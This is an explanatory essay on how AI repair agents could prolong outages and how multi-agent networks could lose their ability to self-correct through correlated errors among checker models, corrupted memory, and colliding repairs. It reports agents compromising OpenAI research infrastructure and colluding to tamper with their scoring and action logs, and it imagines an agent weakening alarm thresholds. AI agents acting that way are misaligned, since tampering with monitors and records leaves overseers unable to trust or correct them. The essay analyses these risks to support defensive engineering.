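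Reuters, which reported on the memos, did not say where the agents would run. The outage also disrupted Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant. If the new agents reach their model or data through the same gateways as email, or log in through a service that fails when email does, Microsoft will lose them during the outages they are meant to handle. It could avoid this by running them in separate facilities, with their own credentials and a continuously updated copy of the diagnostic data. It would then have to test this setup by cutting the agents off from everything else.

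Agents can also add to an overload, because several hundred of them can each send a stream of queries to the same logs, while a person reads one graph at a time. In one incident that SNAFUcatchers studied, commands from just a few human engineers made a slow log system even slower. Microsoft would need to limit its agents' queries during an outage, or give them access only to the copy.

Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, is sceptical for another reason, doubting that agents can make up for the people who leave Microsoft. The company has spent the past year cutting staff and is offering buyouts to 60,000 more employees, over a quarter of those who remain. If experienced engineers leave because agents can do most of the diagnosis, fewer people will be able to diagnose an outage that also disables the agents.

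### When the agent makes the change

Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage, but Landymore writes that Amazon and Meta have both had critical incidents after an agent malfunctioned or people used one recklessly. After such an incident, a company will probably tighten the rules on who may use the agent if it blames the engineer, or restrict what the agent can do if it blames the agent. Both explanations can often fit the same incident, since an agent usually does its damage with permissions that somebody gave it.

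At OpenAI, agents' actions led to downtime less directly. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July 2026 the company shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents had not broken the service itself. Some training later resumed under tighter controls.

Agents may also contribute to outages by increasing the number of changes. Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency told Congress that the run of outages in mid-November was related to work on fixing security vulnerabilities. Hochstein listed nine outages from that week and found explicit reporting of such a link for only one, at the NSA. The worry is still reasonable, because if agents help a team patch twice as often and each patch is as risky as before, the team will have twice as many bad patches. The team benefits only if the agents'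 checks catch more than half of the bad patches, or if the vulnerabilities it fixes would have done more harm than the outages.

A bad change does more damage when it is made quickly. An agent in Autonomous mode could work as fast as the script that deleted Atlassian's sites and report only when it had finished. The limits that AWS put on its server-removal tool after the S3 outage would also suit agents, because they apply no matter who or what gives the command.

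### A second model, and people who can do without one

A company can prepare to lose its usual model by arranging for a second one from another provider. A second model from the same provider isn't enough, as the fault on 23 November showed. The company also has to find out where the second provider's models run, and test the second model on real incidents, because instructions and tools that work well with one model may work badly with another.

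A model that runs on the company's own hardware removes more dependencies, because it needs no outside provider or internet connection. A machine in the operations centre could hold the model along with copies of the runbooks and the network map. The model would probably be weaker than the best rented one, but it might be good enough to explain an obscure error message to an engineer while the network is down. It has to run outside the cluster it is supposed to help repair, and somebody has to keep the copies of the runbooks and map up to date.

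Neither kind of fallback helps if the login or the control plane has failed, so people still need to know how to make the repair themselves. That ability may be fading. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI staff now use human-run support channels less, partly because agents do some of the work. In a survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and researchers are not on-call engineers, but the answer gives some idea of how much people rely on these tools.

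Engineers who rarely read logs may become slow at it, as AWS's support staff were with their backup status tool. A team could keep in practice by handling one small incident a month with its agents switched off. Each of these incidents would take longer, perhaps an hour instead of 28 minutes, which would add about six hours of work a year.

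## How could networks of AI agents lose the means to correct themselves?

When a single repair agent fails, its engineers are in roughly the same position as before they had one. But companies now run many agents at once and use some to check the others' work. If the checking agents stopped, or kept running but were wrong, the others could go on making mistakes that nobody could catch. Hammond et al. (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems one at a time, although a system that behaves well alone can still do harm as part of a network.

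A network of AI agents might lose the ability to correct itself in at least five ways. The evidence for them ranges from observed cases to conjecture.

### One provider for workers and checkers

Suppose a company uses some agents to change its systems and others to review every change, and all of them rely on one model provider and one login service. If the provider fails completely, everything stops, and the company has an ordinary outage.

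A partial failure is more dangerous. If 60% of calls to the model fail, a working agent may keep retrying until a call succeeds, while a reviewing agent with a time limit times out. Work then piles up if changes have to wait for approval, but if the system lets changes through when the reviewer doesn't answer in time, unreviewed changes reach customers.

For agents, this is still conjecture. Providers do have outages, as Claude did in November 2026, but no published notice describes checkers failing while workers carried on. Hammond et al. expect many agents to keep depending on a few similar models because leading models cost so much to build, though they noted in early 2025 that some newcomers had begun to make competitive models much more cheaply. A fairly simple remedy is for the company to run its reviewers on a second provider with a separate login and refuse any change that nobody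 has reviewed.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

A checker can also run perfectly and still miss the same errors as the agent it checks. Engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The technique works very well if the versions fail independently.

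In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

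Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Instead, this happened on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The common faults the researchers examined occurred at both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different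 people make mistakes on the same parts.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. In the original paper, they acknowledged that the experiment covered only one short program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

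Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entrance test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared across programming languages and vendors.

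Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which any two sound programs could outvote. The worst trios failed on 419 cases, apparently because at least two of their programs shared a fault.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions of each program raised the share of fully correct programs from 88% to 91%. That was less than half the gain expected if the versions had failed independently, and less than a third when one model wrote all the versions.

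### Language models as one another's judges

An agent can miss another agent's errors if it tends to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random picks would have matched 33% of the time, though some extra agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even when different companies had built them. Agents usually check each other's work by judging it rather than writing their own version, and when Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake.

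In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer to 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. The panel did no better than its best member. People also disagree about many of these questions, so some of the "errors" are matters of judgement, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

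Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right about 92% of the time. The majority was wrong on about 7% of the pairs, but would have been wrong on less than 2% if the models had erred independently.

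To express this overlap, Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would supply the same amount of information:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. For these three ρ was 0.56, so they were worth 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 judges. The formula measures statistical information and does not predict how often a vote will be right.

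Judges from different companies were about as closely correlated as three Google models. Using a second provider therefore protects a company well against an outage but much less well against shared mistakes. Even a different type of software may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two specialised grading models made many of the same errors as language models.

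These measurements all come from tests rather than from agents supervising live systems, but the overlap itself is about as well established as anything in this field.

### Three checkers and a blind spot

If three checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) get past all three.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, covering 5% of errors. All three miss every error in the blind spot, and errors outside it add only about 0.01%, so together they miss just over 5%, about fifty times as many as if their misses were independent. This 5% plays the same role for checkers as the beta factor does for repair tools.

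Seven more checkers of the same type would not reduce the 5%. A fourth checker that missed half of all errors, but at random, would cut it to 2.5%. So a mediocre checker of a different type can help more than several excellent ones of the same type. Hossain and colleagues found something similar. The errors of leading models and of small, freely available ones had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves scored 93.3%, so independence does not always make up for poor judgement.

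A company can look for shared blind spots by planting errors and counting how many get past every checker. If a blind spot covers 5% of errors, 60 planted errors have about a 95% chance of revealing it, provided that they resemble real ones. Showing that no more than 0.1% of errors get past every checker would take about 3,000 planted errors, each caught by at least one checker. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA decades ago, made the general point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible amount of testing can establish that different versions of a program fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs.

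### Notes that later repairs rely on

Agents often keep notes for themselves and one another. An agent that has dealt with a fault may add its diagnosis to the runbook, and the next agent may follow it. If the diagnosis was wrong and the service recovered for some other reason, the recovery procedure now includes the mistake.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this loop in a deliberately simple setting. An agent answered a question using records drawn at random from a store, then added its answer to the store, which never deleted anything. The researchers planted false records at the start and did not interfere again. Nearly every run ended with the records either mostly true or almost entirely false. The main runs began with 90% of the records false, more than a sensible company would tolerate, but the same split appeared when only 10% were false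 at the start.

The first few steps largely determined the outcome of a run, so the benefit of adding verified records depended more on when they arrived than on how many there were.

Checking new memory entries for consistency can reduce or increase the share that are false. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) reports that such a check reduced invented facts in an agent's memory by 27% to 32% on two sets of real conversations. When Chen and colleagues tried a similar check on stores where most entries were false, the stores ended up about 99% false, possibly because the check favours whatever the agent already tends to repeat. Chen and colleagues make no claim about how often this happens in real systems, and their results changed a great deal when the agent chose its records by relevance.

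Repeated rewriting loses information even when nobody plants a falsehood. Hammond et al. had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could answer 96% of factual questions from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%, a loss of about 6% of the remaining facts each time. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and a current one would do much better. But even if it lost only 0.5% of the remaining facts each time, agents that rewrote a runbook every week would lose about 23% of its facts in a year.

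Experiments show that this mechanism works, but how often it occurs in practice is unknown. An unchangeable copy of the original runbook would protect against most of it.

### Repairs that collide

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a collision between two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. A bad release had put faulty software on three services, and one agent had to find and repair them all. The other agent was preparing a trial copy of one of those services to receive a small share of users later.

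1. The repair agent listed the faulty services. The trial copy did not exist yet, so it was not on the list.
2. The release agent looked up which version the service was running, found the faulty one, and built the trial copy from it.
3. The repair agent fixed the three services on its list. In a final check it came across the trial copy, but treated it as outside its task.

Both agents reported success, but they left the cluster with a faulty copy that would trigger no alarm until the next release sent users to it. The copy would have been sound if either agent had finished before the other started.

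On ten tasks designed to produce conflicts like this, uncoordinated agents succeeded in only 13% of trials. Lyu and colleagues put a layer of software between the agents and the cluster. It sets the agents' order in advance, notifies an agent when another has changed something it relied on, and stores a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. With this layer, the agents' success rate came within 5% of that of agents working one at a time, and they finished 1.4 times as fast.

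Agents can also undo one another's work. In an experiment in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026), two agents kept adding or removing the same change, and the number of failures stayed at five every round. Uncoordinated agents solved all 17 runs that began without a conflict but none of the 11 that began with one. A single agent solved all 28, which suggests that it is sometimes best to use only one repair agent.

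These collisions also happen outside laboratories. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that parallel changes by copies of the same agent conflicted 19.8% of the time. These conflicts are mostly a nuisance because the software that combines the changes stops until someone resolves the conflict, but a live cluster often has no such step.

The risk rises quickly with the number of agents, because any two can clash. Twenty agents make 190 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of a clash, the chance of at least one clash is about 85%. The agents' combined queries can also add to an overload, as in a retry storm.

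AI agents have collided with one another in everyday programming, but collisions during repairs have appeared only in experiments. In the closest real outage, at AWS in October 2025, simpler automated programs interfered with one another while updating DNS.

### Agents that can reach their own supervision

An agent that maintains a monitoring system can also weaken it, perhaps while following instructions. If asked to reduce false alarms, it might raise a threshold so far that real problems no longer trigger an alarm. AT&T lost its power alarms in 1991 through neglect and bad luck, and an agent could do similar damage in an afternoon. This is conjecture about what could happen during routine maintenance.

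*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that OpenAI agents under evaluation had worked together to interfere with their scoring and with the records of their actions. A company therefore can't assume that agents won't interfere with their supervision just because nobody has asked them to. AWS's rule that its repair agent can't change permission boundaries should also cover alarm settings, logs and the list of people who receive alerts.

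### How far does the comparison with cloud outages hold?

The comparison is strongest on how dependencies arise. Companies share a model provider, as they share a login service, because a good one already exists. Agents also make changes automatically and quickly. Their dependencies are hard to see, perhaps harder than those of ordinary programs, because an agent can start using a new tool or document mid-task.

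The argument is weaker on what people can do about a failure. Engineers at Facebook and Rogers could still reach the equipment in person, and people could do the same if a network of AI agents failed. Staff can cancel an agent's credentials or switch off the machines it runs on. That stops further damage but does not show which earlier change caused the failure. If agents have made thousands of changes, finding the cause could take much longer than it did at Rogers.

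Agents are also easy to replace. A company can swap one model for another in minutes, while training a new network engineer takes years. The swap helps less if the new model reads the same corrupted notes, and the measurements of shared errors suggest that models sold under different brands are more alike than the branding implies. Using many copies of one model does have an advantage, because a developer that corrects a fault in the model can correct it in every copy.

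Agents could shorten more outages than they prolong, which is the best argument against worrying. But they may well reduce total downtime and still make a few failures much harder to end.

The agents' case is worse because a faulty checker is harder to notice than a dead tool. When a tool is down, the page usually won't load or the login fails, but a checker that is wrong keeps approving changes. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a day, of which 10 are faulty, and the checkers normally catch nine. If the checkers broke and approved everything, rejections would drop from nine a day to none, and anybody watching the count would notice. But if one faulty change in twenty falls into a shared blind spot, one gets through every two days from the start, and the rejection count stays the same. After a year, the system contains about 180 of these changes.

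*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a method that looks for cases where several models contradict themselves in the same way. These cases establish a minimum amount of shared error, even if no one knows the right answers. But the method can't detect shared errors when the models' wrong answers are consistent.

### When would a long failure become permanent?

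Service came back in all the outages compared earlier. The engineers still had an intact copy of what they needed or the knowledge to rebuild it, and they could act without the failed system. A permanent failure would require losing several of these at once, which is so far only conjecture for AI agents.

If damage is discovered too late, there may be no undamaged backup left to restore. Atlassian, which kept backups for 30 days, learned of its deletions long before those backups expired. But if agents gradually corrupted the records of a company with the same policy, and nobody noticed for 45 days, every remaining backup would contain some of the damage.

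People might also lose the knowledge needed to repair the system. If agents have written all the documentation and made all the changes for five years, the staff may have no independent understanding of how the system is supposed to work. They could still stop the agents, but they couldn't tell which of the agents' changes were wrong.

A circular dependency could prevent a network of agents from being restarted after a shutdown. If the agents run the data centre that hosts them, and nobody can start it by hand, switching everything off might be permanent. A hospital or a grid operator could also be unable to switch its agents off, even without a circular dependency, because it can't do its work without them for even a day. It might then keep running agents that it knows are faulty.

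None of these conditions is enough by itself. A company with no clean backup can still rebuild by hand if its people know how and its customers can wait.

### Safeguards from cloud engineering

Most of the protections that cloud engineers use have a close equivalent for agents, each with its own weakness.

| Cloud practice | Equivalent for agents | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate provider and login for the recovery path | Checkers on another provider, with credentials that working agents can't use | Models from different providers share many errors |
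| Static stability | Services keep running on their last approved settings when the agents stop | The settings go out of date |
| Backups and soft deletion | Logs and old versions of runbooks that no agent can erase | Copies must outlast the slowest discovery |
| Releases in stages | A new model or instruction reaches a few agents first | Slow-acting errors pass the early stages |
| Limits on the speed of changes | A cap on changes per hour, with an automatic pause | The cap also slows real repairs |
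| Drills | Days with the agents switched off, and planted errors for the checkers | People plant only the errors they can imagine |

Hammond et al. recommend several of the same measures, including varied models, gradual updates, and enforced pauses or a return to earlier behaviour when a system leaves its normal range. They draw on the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. The programs probably did not start the crash, but they made it worse, and a temporary halt in trading interrupted the feedback loop. A stock exchange can close for a few minutes without much harm, but pausing agents that keep a hospital's systems running would be safe only if those systems could manage without them for a while.

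Redundancy works poorly for AI agents. A spare server is useful because two servers seldom break at the same moment, but a second copy of a checker repeats the first one's mistakes. Restarting an agent is also less effective than restarting an ordinary program, since the agent may read the same bad notes and reach the same conclusion. The undo step that Lyu and colleagues register for each action works well for a cluster setting, but it is much less useful once an agent has paid an invoice or emailed a customer.
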